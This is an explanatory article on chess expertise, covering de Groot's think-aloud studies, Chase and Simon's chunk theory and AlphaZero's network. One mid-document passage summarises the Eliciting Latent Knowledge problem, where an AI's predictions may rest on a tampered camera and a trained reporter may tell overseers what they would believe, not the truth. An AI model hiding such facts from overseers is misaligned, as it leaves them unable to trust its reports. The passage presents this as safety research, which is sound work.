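# Chess expertise and chess networks: chunks, templates, and reading out what a player knows

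## What a chess evaluation is, and two ways of getting at it

Chess masters can look at an unfamiliar position for a few seconds and form a sound opinion of which side stands better, often without being able to say how they reached it. Psychologists have run experiments on this skill since 1938, when the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot began asking strong players to think aloud over positions. More recently, computer scientists have begun to study chess-playing neural networks, which play far better than any human when combined with a search program, but whose moves come without explanation. Both groups of researchers have to work out what a player knows about a position when the player's own account may be incomplete, wrong or missing.

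An evaluation is a judgement of how good a position is for the side to move, or how good a particular move is. Players arrive at evaluations by search, recognition, or a mixture of the two.

### A pawn race

In an ending with three pieces left, White has a king on a1 and a pawn on h4, and Black has a king on c4. If White can get the pawn to h8 and promote it to a queen, the win is routine. White's king is too far away to help, so the result depends on whether Black's king can catch the pawn.

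Search means working through possible moves and replies before choosing. If White moves first, play goes 1.h5 Kd5 2.h6 Ke6 3.h7 Kf7 4.h8=Q, and Black is one move too late to stop the pawn. If Black moves first, it goes 1...Kd5 2.h5 Ke6 3.h6 Kf7 4.h7 Kg7, and the king takes the pawn next move and the game is drawn. Chess programs do this systematically. The documentation of Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, describes the basic method, which is called minimax. The program tries each move and each reply, gives every resulting position a number, and picks the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's best reply.

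An experienced player can judge the position by recognition, using a familiar pattern instead of counting moves. The player pictures a square whose side runs from the pawn to its promotion square, here with corners on h4, h8, d8 and d4. A king that is inside the square, or can step into it on its own move, catches the pawn. Black's king is one file outside, so White to move wins and Black to move draws.

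Recognition and look-ahead search are hard to separate in a full game. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* reports that a top grandmaster's rated skill was only slightly lower when he played about six grandmasters at once than under tournament conditions, although simultaneous play leaves little time to look ahead. Recognition must therefore supply a good deal of his strength. How much is less clear, since a grandmaster can still search several moves deep in a few seconds. The result also does not show what he recognises. The best-known proposal is the chunk, a familiar group of pieces that a player takes in as one unit.

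The pawn race has an exact evaluation, either a win or a draw. For most positions, an engine can give only an estimate. Engines traditionally expressed their estimates in pawns, so +1 meant an advantage worth about one extra pawn. Stockfish now scales its evaluations so that +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. An evaluation of 0.0 means that both sides have equal chances and the game will almost certainly be a draw.

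### Elo

The standard measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings matter. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, give the formula that US Chess applies to established players. A player rated $R$ who meets an opponent rated $R_i$ has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R - R_i)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Suppose a player rated 2075 meets one rated 2000. The lead is 75 points, and 75/400 is 0.1875. Ten to the power −0.1875 is about 0.649, so the expected score is 1/1.649, or 0.606. Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect about 61 points. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a table in place of the formula and puts the expected score at 0.60 for any lead from 69 to 76 points.

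An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so a score of 0.6 doesn't necessarily mean a 60% chance of winning. Twenty-one wins and 79 draws produce nearly the same total as 61 wins and 39 losses. This matters for engines, which draw most of their games against each other. Stockfish's documentation gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing victory that the formula converts into a lead of only about 60 points. Ratings from separate pools of players are also hard to compare. To place Stockfish on the human scale, a human would need at least a handful of wins and draws against it.

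### Verdict, reasons and process

Someone studying what a player knows about the pawn race might want to learn the verdict, the reasons for it, or the process that produced it. The verdict is that White, to move, wins. The reasons are that Black's king is outside the square and White promotes in time. The process is how the player reached the verdict, whether by counting, seeing the square, or remembering the position from a book.

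A player can easily give a correct verdict and a good reason for it without that reason being how they reached it. For example, a player who counted the moves may cite the rule of the square when a pupil asks why, because the rule is easier to teach.

A report is what a player says about its own thinking, during or after the fact. A read-out is an inference about what the player knows, drawn from its behaviour, brain or internal activations rather than from what it says. For the pawn race, a psychologist could get a report by asking "How did you know?" and a read-out by timing the player on many races of different lengths. A player who counts should take longer when the pawn has further to go, while one who sees the square should take about the same time on every race.

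Reports are easy to collect and can reveal things the researcher had not thought of, but they depend on the player having access to the knowledge and describing it accurately. A read-out avoids that dependence. However, the researcher usually has to decide beforehand what to look for, and then show that the measurement picked up that thing and not something that merely accompanies it.

### From board to move in a chess network

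In older engines the reasons were open to inspection. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the Stockfish of 2016 in some detail. Its evaluation was a weighted sum of terms that people had written by hand, among them material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and possession of both bishops. Anyone could print the terms and see which of them had tipped the balance. (The sum was reliable only in quiet positions, so the engine first played out any pending captures and checks.)

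Silver and colleagues, at the company DeepMind, built AlphaZero without any such terms. It began with random settings and the rules of chess, and learned from games against itself. Its core is a neural network, which turns a board into two outputs in a series of steps. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe the version that they studied:

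1. The board goes in as a stack of 8×8 grids of numbers. Twelve of them mark the squares of the six types of piece for each side, with a 1 where a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. For the pawn race, three of those twelve grids would contain a single 1 and the other nine would be empty. Further grids hold the seven preceding positions, castling rights and the like, 119 in all.
2. The numbers pass through 20 layers. Each layer takes the result of the previous one, computes an adjustment from it, adds the two together and sets anything negative to zero. The numbers that come out of a layer are its activations, and there are 16,384 of them per layer.
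3. Two small final stages, or heads, work from the activations of the last layer. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move. The value head gives a single number, the expected result of the game, on a scale where +1 is a win for the side to move, 0 a draw and −1 a loss.

In the pawn race a well-trained network should produce a value near +1 with White to move and near 0 with Black to move.

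AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one line at a time. Each line starts from the current position and follows moves that have a high policy probability, have led to good values so far, and have had few visits. When the line reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and that value feeds into the averages of the moves that led there. After many lines, 800 per move in training, the program generally plays the move with the most visits, which may not be the one with the highest policy probability. The policy thus limits the breadth of the search, and the value limits its depth because the program need not play every line out to checkmate. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes these two roles.

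Silver and colleagues argue that averaging evaluations over many positions tends to cancel a network's occasional large errors, whereas minimax carries them up to the root of the tree. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and in a 100-game match it won 28 games and drew 72. By the Elo formula, that result corresponds to a lead of about 100 points.

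After each self-play game, training shifts the network's value towards the game's result and its policy towards the proportions in which the search visited the moves. A single pass through the trained network can therefore approximate which moves a search would favour. This is the closest AlphaZero comes to a master's recognition, and it is why McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search to get at what they call the "intuitive" side of chess.

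Such a network gives its verdict directly as the value output, and a programmer can log every position the search visits. Neither shows how the network gets from the board to its policy and value outputs. A value of +0.4 could rest on an extra pawn, an exposed enemy king, or something players have no word for, and the number alone doesn't show which. The activations may also contain knowledge that never reaches the output. A middle layer could encode that a particular sacrifice works while later layers outweigh that information, so that the policy favors another move and the value doesn't reflect the sacrifice.

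### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. A concept here is any function that assigns each position a number or a yes-or-no answer, such as "the defending king is outside the square". A researcher runs thousands of positions through the network, records the activations at one layer, uses a fixed rule to compute the correct answer for each position, and trains the probe on most of these pairs of activations and answers. If the probe then predicts the concept well on the remaining positions, that layer contains the information in a form that a simple model can use.

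A probe can find a concept in a layer even if the network doesn't use it. The input already contains everything the concept depends on, so some trace of it may survive in the layer without affecting the move. The probe could also be detecting something correlated with the concept. For example, most positions with the defending king outside the square are wins for the side with the pawn, so a probe for that concept could score well on a layer that represented only "winning". McGrath and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, to check that the network had added something, and on random numbers, to check that the probe could not fit just anything. They still say explicitly that their method measures correlation and not causation.

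An intervention tests directly whether the network uses the information a probe finds. The researcher changes the activations partway through a pass and observes the effect on the output. In the pawn race, one could leave the board as it is, alter the activations so that the probe's answer flips from "outside the square" to "inside", and see whether the value drops from a win towards a draw. If it does, and random changes of the same size do not have that effect, there is much stronger evidence that the network uses this information. The evidence is still not conclusive, because the alteration may have disturbed other information stored in the same activations. A null result is also hard to interpret, because the network may compute the same fact in a second place.

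### Eliciting latent knowledge

AI safety researchers have a general version of this problem. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people approve the series whose predicted video looks good. Some videos look good only because someone has tampered with the camera. To predict such a video, the AI must represent the tampering internally, even though the video does not show it. The problem is how to train the system to reveal such facts. According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common way to find out what a model has encoded is some variation on asking it. Christiano and colleagues consider training a "reporter" on cases where people are sure of the right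 answer, in the hope that it will also answer honestly in harder ones. But a reporter that translates the predictor's internal state into human terms would do no better in that training than one that works out what a human would believe after watching the video. Their answers would differ only where the human would be fooled. ARC considers the core difficulty to be learning how to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

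Chess is a convenient place to try this out because someone other than the player can check the answer. For positions with up to six pieces, and some with seven, programmers have worked backwards from every possible ending and stored the best move in tables, so the correct result of the pawn race can be looked up. With more pieces, a strong engine is a far better judge than any human. Suppose a researcher trained a reporter for AlphaZero on the comments of human annotators. The reporter might repeat the annotators' mistakes on positions they misjudge, and the researcher could use an engine to detect this. Programmers have also already written functions for many chess concepts, and McGrath and colleagues used Stockfish's functions for their probes. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it cannot have copied any human concept in its activations from human play.

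The checking has limits. Outside the tables, an engine's evaluation is an estimate, and Stockfish skips so many moves to save time that it sometimes misses a short forced mate until it has searched very deep. More importantly, an engine can confirm that a sacrifice works, but not that a grandmaster or a network chose it for the reason that a report or a probe suggests.

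## De Groot's masters thinking aloud, 1938 to 1943

In the autumn of 1938 a tournament brought several foreign grandmasters to the Netherlands. De Groot, then a psychology student in Amsterdam, persuaded some of them to think aloud over unfamiliar positions. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (De Groot, 1978) describes the experiments and prints many of the protocols, the written records of these sessions. Six of his subjects were grandmasters, including Alexander Alekhine, the reigning world champion, and Max Euwe, who had lost the title to Alekhine a year earlier. The others were four masters, two women's champions of the Netherlands, five "experts" (strong club players one class below master) and five weaker club players.

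The player looked away while de Groot set up a position, nearly always from a real game. The player then had to choose a move as if playing in a tournament, and say everything that came to mind, mistakes included. If a player fell silent for long, de Groot asked what they were thinking. He ended the session only when the player made a move on the board, because several people announced a move and then went on thinking. He had no tape recorder, so he wrote everything down by hand. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes on average. Conditions varied, and Savielly Tartakower did one of his sessions aboard a ship in Weymouth harbour while the British were searching it for contraband.

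Nineteen players saw position A, which de Groot took from a game he had won in 1936. White can make several captures in the centre, and one of them, bishop takes knight on d5, wins by force. Weaker players find it hard even to consider this move because it gives up what looks like White's best attacking piece. If Black recaptures with the other knight or with a bishop, White wins material within a few moves. If Black recaptures with a pawn, the remaining knight must keep defending a bishop, and White can steadily add to the pressure. The complete proof is long, but a player doesn't need it to choose the move.

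To compare protocols, de Groot reduced each one to a string of letters. Each letter stood for a first move that the player examined, and he repeated it whenever the player returned to that move or started on it afresh. From the string he could count how many different first moves a player had examined and how often the player had returned to one. He also sorted the statements into problems, intentions, calculations and verdicts, and he concedes that this sorting rested on his own judgement. *Thinking Aloud Indicators in Chess Players’ Complex Problem-Solving in a Three-Move Experiment* (Przewoźnik and Biela, 2024) still uses much the same counts, on 200 pages of protocols from 16 advanced players.

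### An endgame in four phases

De Groot's main worked example is a protocol by the Dutch master Nico Cortlever from October 1939. Cortlever has Black in an endgame, with a rook and two bishops against two rooks and too many pawns. No move is provably best. Black needs a plan, either to block the pawns or to attack the White king.

Cortlever begins by counting the pawns. He finds the position difficult and thinks he should be badly off on numbers, but he finds it pleasant to play. He mentions a few moves, among them 1...Rb8, and sketches both plans. De Groot calls this phase "orientation". It took up nearly a quarter of the text in his protocols, partly because the player was new to the position, whereas in a real game he would have played the moves leading up to it.

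During the exploration that follows, Cortlever tries 1...Kf8 to keep a White rook out, dislikes 1...h5, and rejects 1...Rb8 because White's rook can come to e7. Then he notices that 1...Rb8 attacks a pawn, so White has no time for the rook move. He follows 1...Rb8 a little further, doesn't like what he finds, and decides his position is bad after all.

In the third phase, investigation, he follows some of his ideas further than before. He dismisses three moves in a few words each and returns to 1...Rb8, this time with the idea of pushing the h-pawn and moving the rook across the board to attack the White king. "Maybe not so crazy," he says, his first favorable comment on any line.

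In the last phase, proof, he runs through the attack once more and asks himself whether he is really achieving anything, but doesn't answer. He glances at two other moves, finds them slow or pointless, remarks that the rook has to do something, and plays 1...Rb8.

De Groot counted 14 fresh starts by Cortlever in 15 minutes, on seven different moves, with five of the starts on the move he finally played. Cortlever kept coming back to moves and taking them further each time, which de Groot calls progressive deepening. De Groot also points out that the argument for the chosen move is almost never complete. Some uncertainty remains, and the player decides on a feeling or a hunch.

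### Counting the search

De Groot expected masters to choose better moves and calculate further ahead. They did choose better moves. The table compares five grandmasters with five experts on position A. Depth is in half-moves, so a move by White and Black's reply count as two.

| Average per player | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time, minutes | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
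| Deepest line, half-moves | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Moves mentioned, at any depth | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Moves mentioned per minute | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Players who chose the winning move | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The grandmasters and experts searched alike, apart from a modest difference in speed. Both groups were extremely selective. White has 56 legal moves in position A, and hardly anyone looked at more than half a dozen. Alekhine's deepest line was five half-moves long, while one expert calculated ten half-moves deep, as far as any grandmaster. That expert took 22 minutes and then retreated the bishop he should have exchanged.

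The comparison used a small sample of ten people and one position, and it covered only grandmasters and experts. De Groot did find that weaker players searched differently. The women's champions and the weaker club players took more than 20 minutes on average over position A, and they rarely went back to a move. One of them spent 28 minutes on nine different moves and returned to none. De Groot regarded this as poor organisation of thought, because a player who doesn't return to a move cannot deepen the analysis of it step by step. His result that search doesn't separate grandmasters from experts therefore doesn't show that search is the same at every level.

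### Where the move came from

If the grandmasters did not search more, they must have searched better lines, but the protocols show very little about how they found them. Alekhine is first reminded of an old tournament game, then asks himself which moves are worth considering and immediately names the winning capture. He gives his reasons only afterwards, and nothing in the protocol shows why he thought of that capture first. Cortlever likewise mentions 1...Rb8 as an example in his first remarks and plays it a quarter of an hour later.

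This was common but not universal. The American grandmaster Reuben Fine found the winning capture only after about six minutes, when it came up in a line he was calculating for another purpose. Euwe listed it early among possible exchanges but discovered how strong it was by calculating it. These two protocols do show something of how the player reached his verdict.

The expert who retreated his bishop is perhaps the most interesting case. He examined the winning capture again and again without finding a clear advantage. He said that it looked strong and added, "I don't know why I cling so" to it. Then he played something else. It seems that he had a correct evaluation of the move, could not justify it, and trusted his calculations instead. (One should be careful with a single remark. Players also cling to bad moves.)

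De Groot lists several reasons why a protocol has gaps. Some steps never reach awareness, some pass too quickly for speech, and some are not in words. Players also sometimes suppress an idea once they see that it is wrong. The gaps tend to fall between lines of calculation, when the player looks around the board for something new, and the record there often shows only a pause. Talking also changes the thinking. Most players said that it slowed them down, and de Groot suspected that it made them more systematic than usual. It hardly bothered Euwe, who thought his protocols were a fair picture of his play, but the grandmaster Salo Flohr kept falling silent. Tartakower, a journalist, filled the start of one session with elegant but noncommittal remarks about the position.

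### A few seconds at the board

De Groot therefore looked for the difference in the first seconds, before players have much to report. In 1944 Cortlever picked 16 positions for him from little-known master games. Players saw each position for 2 to 15 seconds, took about half a minute to collect their thoughts, and then reproduced it from memory. This kind of recall task is a way to read out what a player knows, although de Groot also asked for comments.

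In 1927, the Soviet psychologists Djakow, Rudik and Petrovsky had published an experiment similar to de Groot's. They showed masters a composed chess problem for one minute and asked them to rebuild it. The masters scored about three times as high as people who did not play chess, and the psychologists concluded that a master's chess memory is a professional memory built by experience. De Groot agreed but thought the evidence was too weak. The experiment used only one, unnatural position, and a minute gave the masters time to do much more than look at it. Any competent club player would also have beaten people who didn't know the game.

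His own subjects all played. He awarded roughly a point for each piece in the right place and took points off for errors. Over 14 positions, with a maximum of 234 points, the scores were:

| Player | Points | Share of maximum | Perfect positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euwe, grandmaster | 217 | 93% | 5 |
| De Groot, master | 217 | 93% | 4 |
| An expert, champion of Utrecht in 1942 | 158 | 68% | 0 |
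| A club player | 119 | 51% | 0 |

The two weaker players even had slightly longer to look at some of the positions. The big drop in scores is between master and expert, close to where the search statistics had shown almost no difference between stronger and weaker players. But the experiment had only one person per class, and one of the four had designed it. De Groot argued that a gap this large needed little further support. The scores alone also don't rule out that masters simply have better memories, a possibility the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon later tested with randomly placed pieces.

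The comments give a better idea of what the masters were taking in. They described whole groups of pieces, such as a castled king with its pawns, and what the pieces could do to one another. In one position, an error in setting up the board had left Black without a bishop. De Groot, as the subject, got almost every piece right and then searched for some time for the missing one. He ruled out square after square because his pawn had had only one attacker, or because Black had been able to castle. He remembered these relations better than whether there was a bishop. The recall scores therefore include some reasoning, as when Euwe filled one gap by deducing that the piece there must be a knight.

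After five seconds with another position, Euwe named a rook sacrifice, the only winning move. De Groot, shown the same position, named the move the player had chosen in the game. A master can evidently find a candidate move at first look, as well as take in the arrangement of the pieces.

De Groot inferred that the master's advantage comes from perception trained by experience, and that it applies to imagined positions as much as to the one on the board. This would explain the search statistics. A grandmaster and an expert may both calculate seven half-moves ahead, but the grandmaster picks a better line and judges its final position more accurately.

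### Whether stronger players look further ahead

At a discussion years later, Fine himself objected that the search statistics count only what players reported, and that a master may run through many short calculations too fast to mention or even remember. De Groot replied that players sometimes flatly denied having looked at a move, and that he believed them. But he accepted that "seeing" that a pawn is safe and very quickly calculating that it is safe are hard, perhaps impossible, to tell apart. His table therefore shows only that players reported searching to equal depths.

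Position A is also a rather poor test of how deep a grandmaster can search. Looking only a few moves ahead shows why the winning capture is good, and the grandmasters stopped once they had seen this. Alekhine ended by saying that he would play this move if he were short of time. De Groot took him to mean that he would have gone to much more trouble in a serious game.

Later think-aloud studies had mixed results. In 1981 the psychologist Neil Charness found that, below master level, higher-rated players searched deeper. Another psychologist, Dennis Holding, went further and argued that chess skill rests on search, general knowledge and evaluation, with pattern recognition playing little part. But when researchers repeated the think-aloud procedure in this century with 22 players on two positions, the results broadly supported de Groot. As in his own figures, the clearest difference was in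 speed, with grandmasters and international masters searching faster than experts and class A players.

The strongest evidence that experts search deeper comes from another game and doesn't rely on players' reports. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) argue that chess is too complex to allow good estimates of how far people plan. They used a version of four-in-a-row, which is much simpler but still rewards looking several moves ahead. They wrote a program that searches through moves guided by a rough evaluation of each position, and adjusted it until its choices matched a given player's. The depth of the adjusted program's search estimates how far that player plans. This estimate depends on how well the program models the player, so they checked the program against moves, response times and eye movements. Planning depth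 rose with expertise, both in the laboratory and among a large number of people playing on their phones.

The same study found that experienced players also remembered and reconstructed positions more accurately, as de Groot had found in chess. SciTechDaily reported that they planned better because they recognized patterns faster and more accurately. If that is right, recognition can help players search deeper, because a player who can discard most replies at a glance has more time to follow the rest.

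Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, accept that four-in-a-row players searched deeper as they improved, and note that the game is relatively simple. The result doesn't directly contradict de Groot's, because he compared grandmasters with experts who already had years of practice, while newcomers to four-in-a-row can still learn a great deal about looking ahead. But it does rule out reading his table as a general law that search depth doesn't change with skill. De Groot's narrower finding still holds, that strong players can search equally far, by their own account, and differ greatly in the moves they choose. Lack of depth doesn't explain why his experts missed the capture on d5, since the lines that justify it are shorter than many they calculated.

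## Chase and Simon's measurement of chunks

De Groot's recall scores showed how many pieces a master remembered, but not how the master had grouped them. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University tried to identify the groups. They started from the idea that a master's short-term memory holds the same number of items as anyone else's, perhaps five to seven, and that only the size of the items differs. A beginner's item may be a single pawn, while a master's may be a castled king with three pawns and a knight, which the master knows from many games and recognises as one chunk. Short-term memory then only has to hold a label for the chunk, and long-term memory supplies the pieces.

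Chase and Simon inferred players' chunks from the timing of their hand movements as they set up pieces. They didn't ask players to describe their chunks because they thought that players take in a board too fast to describe it accurately, and probably without being aware of how they do it. Eye movements wouldn't have been enough either, since they show roughly where a player is looking but not which pieces the player connects. The chunks Chase and Simon reported are therefore a read-out, and their results depend on the rule that turns pauses into chunks.

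### Glances and pauses

Chase and Simon tested a master, a class A player (two classes below master) and a beginner. They used middle-game positions with about 25 pieces and endgame positions with 12 to 15, all taken from published games. They also made random positions by scattering the pieces of a real position over the board.

In the copying task, the player rebuilt a position from a second board to their left as quickly as possible, looking across as often as necessary. Chase and Simon assumed that players would pick up one chunk per glance. Video recordings showed that pieces placed after the same glance usually followed each other within two seconds. When the player looked across again before placing the next piece, the gap between pieces averaged about three seconds.

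The recall task followed de Groot's and gave players five seconds to look at each position, so there were no glances to count. Chase and Simon instead timed the pauses between placements and treated any pause longer than two seconds as the start of a new chunk. If a player quickly placed three pawns and a king, waited three seconds, and then placed a rook on the other side of the board, the first four pieces would count as one chunk and the rook would begin another.

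To check the rule, they recorded whether each piece and the one placed just before it were of the same colour, were of the same kind, or stood on adjacent squares, and whether one attacked or defended the other. The table gives some combinations of these relations as shares of all successive pairs from game positions. The last column gives each combination's share among pairs picked at random.

| Relation between successive pieces | Copying, same glance | Recall, gap up to 2 s | Copying, new glance | Recall, gap over 2 s | Random pairs |
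|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 3% | 3% | 20% | 26% | 32% |
| Adjacent, same colour and kind (mostly pawns side by side) | 16% | 22% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| The same, with one defending the other (mostly pawn chains) | 23% | 18% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Adjacent, same colour, different kinds, with one defending the other | 15% | 20% | 11% | 19% | 5% |

Players hardly ever placed two unrelated pieces after one glance or in quick succession, although nearly a third of all possible pairs are unrelated. After a new glance or a long pause, the pairs looked much more like random ones. Short gaps in recall closely resembled single glances in copying, with a correlation of 0.89 across all the combinations of relations. The correlation between long gaps and new glances was 0.91. The exception is the last row, where a defended neighbour is common even after a long pause. Chase and Simon attribute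 this to players using the half-built board as a cue for what comes next.

Most of the master's chunks were ordinary. Over 14 positions he produced 77 groups of two or more pieces, and 60 of them were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour. A piece and the one it attacked were rarely in the same chunk unless they stood next to each other. However, Chase and Simon also looked for the strongest attacks in these positions, and in 11 of 18 cases the master had put at least two of the attacking pieces in the same chunk. These pieces often had no direct relation to each other except a common target, usually the enemy king.

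Others have tested the grouping without relying on pauses. *Expert Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) describes a 1976 experiment in which Peter Frey and Peter Adesman built up a position over six slides, adding about four pieces each time. Players remembered the position better when each slide added a chunk than when it added pieces column by column. They even did better than players who saw the entire position for the same 12 seconds. This would be hard to explain if chunks were only a by-product of how people put pieces on a board.

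### Chunks times pieces

Chase and Simon began with a simple calculation. If a master remembers 20 pieces and has room for about five chunks, each chunk must contain about four pieces. Weaker players should hold the same number of chunks, but smaller ones. The middle-game results were:

| | Master | Class A | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks per position | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Pieces per chunk | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
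| Chunks × pieces | 19 | 12 | 10 |
| Pieces on the correct square | 16 | 8 | 4 |

Multiplying the number of chunks by the pieces per chunk gives more than the number of correct pieces because the chunks include misplaced ones. The number of chunks is within the usual estimate of short-term memory capacity at the time, seven plus or minus two. But the master placed about 1.9 times as many pieces as the beginner, with 1.45 times as many chunks and only 1.3 times as many pieces in each. The number of chunks, which should be constant under the theory, accounted for more of the difference than their size.

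Chase and Simon acknowledged the problem and suggested two explanations. The master might link chunks together in a larger structure, or he might fill in pieces from general knowledge of where they usually stand. De Groot had pointed out that a person can get more than 44% of the pieces right just by setting up a typical master position. Chase and Simon tried to exclude such guesses by cutting off the record at any very long pause that was followed by mostly wrong pieces. That rule works less well for a master, because his guesses are more often right.

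### Larger chunks on a screen

Gobet and Simon repeated both tasks in the 1990s with 26 players, who used a mouse to place pieces on a computer screen. After correcting for the time needed to move the mouse, they found almost the same two-second boundary. About 80% of the gaps within a glance were shorter than two seconds, compared with 1% of those between glances. The relations between pieces also followed the 1973 pattern.

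The chunk sizes differed from those in the 1973 study. The masters' largest chunk in a recalled position averaged almost 17 pieces, whereas the 1973 master's was typically five. Masters also recalled less than one chunk more than class A players, which is closer to the theory's original prediction. Gobet and Simon think the original method broke up large chunks, because a player can hold only a few pieces in one hand and has to stop to pick up more. They add that the 1973 master was in his mid-forties and out of practice.

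Using a mouse could make separate chunks look like one, since a player can think of the next group while still moving the last piece of the previous one. Gobet and Simon reply that this would have evened out the gaps, which it did not, and that it doesn't explain why masters would be affected more than others. This is reasonable, but a run of 17 pieces could still be several units that the master recalls in a practised order.

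In 2004 Gobet and Clarkson, in *Chunks in expert memory*, compared the two methods on the same 12 people. The players recalled as many pieces on the screen as on a real board, but the masters' largest chunk averaged 14.8 pieces on the screen and 7.5 on a real board. On the screen, players of every level recalled fewer than three chunks per position. On real boards with game positions, masters recalled 4.5 chunks and club players 4.8. Gobet and Clarkson again attribute these higher counts to how few pieces a hand can hold.

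The masters placed about 22 pieces, counting both correct and incorrect placements. If one chunk contains 15 of them, only about seven remain for one or two other chunks. Chunks this large do not fit the 1973 theory, and Gobet and Simon had already proposed a larger unit, the template, to account for them.

However, part of the drop from seven chunks to three comes from how the researchers counted. Chase and Simon counted a piece placed on its own as a chunk, while Gobet and Clarkson required at least two pieces, because single pieces are often guesses. The master in Chase and Simon's 1973 study recalled 77 groups of two or more pieces over 14 positions, an average of 5.5 per position, which is close to the 4.5 that Gobet and Clarkson's masters recalled on real boards.

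Gobet and Clarkson also asked their players to circle the groups they saw in each position, which is closer to self-report. The circled groups averaged about four pieces, compared with almost ten for the chunks from copying. Most circled groups fell within a chunk, but only about a third of the chunks matched a circled group. The players did this task last, for 28 positions, and many had lost interest. One novice sometimes circled all the white pieces and all the black ones. In an earlier experiment by Michelene Chi, the groups players drew had matched the timing of their placements better. Her players took about three seconds to place a piece when moving from one drawn group to another, and half as long when staying within a group.

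### Random positions as a control

Chase and Simon used random positions to test whether masters simply have better memories. De Groot and his students had run the same test in Amsterdam in 1964. According to Gobet (1998), in *Memory for the Meaningless*, they found that players of all levels did equally badly, and considered the result too obvious to publish. In Chase and Simon's experiment, the master got about two pieces right, the class A player two and a half, and the beginner three. Textbooks have since cited this result as proof that a master's memory advantage disappears when the position makes no sense.

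Stronger players' advantage in recall is much smaller for random positions than for game positions, but it doesn't disappear. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for ten seconds or less. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in every experiment except Chase and Simon's. If strength made no difference, the strongest group would do better in at least 12 of the 13 with a probability of 14/8192, or about 0.0017. Most of the individual experiments had too few players to detect the effect. Players recalled about one more piece in random positions, and about five more in game positions, for each extra 400 Elo points.

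Better guessing doesn't seem to be the reason, since masters did not put more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did. Gobet and Simon suggest that a few familiar patterns turn up in random positions by accident, and that a player who knows more patterns will recognise more of them. A computer model by Gobet shows that this is enough to produce the effect. The program learned patterns from master games and then tried to recall random positions. With 1,000 patterns it recalled 10.5% of the pieces, with 10,000 it recalled 15.6%, and with 100,000 it recalled 20.3%. Class A players, experts and masters scored 11.7%, 17.0% and 23.7%. (Gobet calls the match between numbers of patterns and classes of player rather loose.)

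Random boards are still a largely sound control for general memory ability. Strong players have shown no advantage in memory tests unrelated to chess, and their small advantage on random boards is what one would expect if their skill comes from stored patterns. Chase and Simon were also able, by chance, to test another explanation, that masters remember whole games. In a second set of nine positions, their master recognised the game in four cases, always within a second. He recalled 83% of the pieces in those four positions and 79% in the other five.

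### The estimate of 50,000 chunks

Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program called MAPP in 1973 to simulate the recall task. It stored patterns of pieces in a sorting tree, where a series of tests on the pieces leads to a known pattern. When the program recognised a pattern on the board, it put a label for it in a small short-term memory. To rebuild the position, as the Chessprogramming wiki explains, it turned the labels back into pieces on particular squares. Gobet and Simon report that it matched the percentage of pieces recalled by a class A player, as well as the kinds of pieces and the relations between them. (The wiki gives a figure of 73% correct for some experiments, which would be closer to the master.)

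Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from these runs that the program would need between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns to perform like an expert. Later writers usually quote the estimate as 50,000, which is about the vocabulary of a college-educated adult, so it's not an unreasonable number to learn. But nobody has counted a master's chunks. The estimate assumes that people recall positions by recognising stored patterns, as the program does, and not by working out where a piece must be. It also assumes that the same pattern in another colour or on other squares is a separate chunk.

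The extrapolation is also sensitive to the recall score chosen as the target. In later simulations by Gobet and Simon, recall rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks, so every tenfold increase added the same number of percentage points. If a tenfold increase adds 20 points, lowering the target by ten points cuts the number of chunks needed by a factor of about three, from 50,000 to 16,000. The 1973 master's scores differed by 19 points, with 62% on one set of positions and 81% on another.

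Dennis Holding, the advocate of search, argued that 2,500 chunks might be enough. The same chunk could serve for both colours, and anywhere on the board if it recorded only the relations between pieces, such as a bishop attacking a knight that a pawn protects.

### Mirrored boards

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested Holding's idea by showing 25 players ordinary positions and three kinds of mirror image. One swapped White's and Black's positions. Another swapped left and right, so a king castled on g1 appeared on b1. The third did both. All three preserve every attack and defence, and apart from castling rights they don't change who is winning. If chunks recorded only relations, players should have recalled all four kinds of position equally well.

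Swapping left and right lowered recall from 77% to 63% for masters, from 50% to 39% for experts and from 35% to 28% for class A players. The average loss was 10.3 points, compared with 11.4 points in the same test for a program that stored every pattern with its exact squares. Swapping only the two sides made no reliable difference to the players.

Earlier work by the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma fits with this. He swapped two quarters of a position, and players remembered the pieces in those quarters even less well than randomly placed pieces. When he instead combined quarters from four different games but left each in its original place, players recalled the result about as well as a real position.

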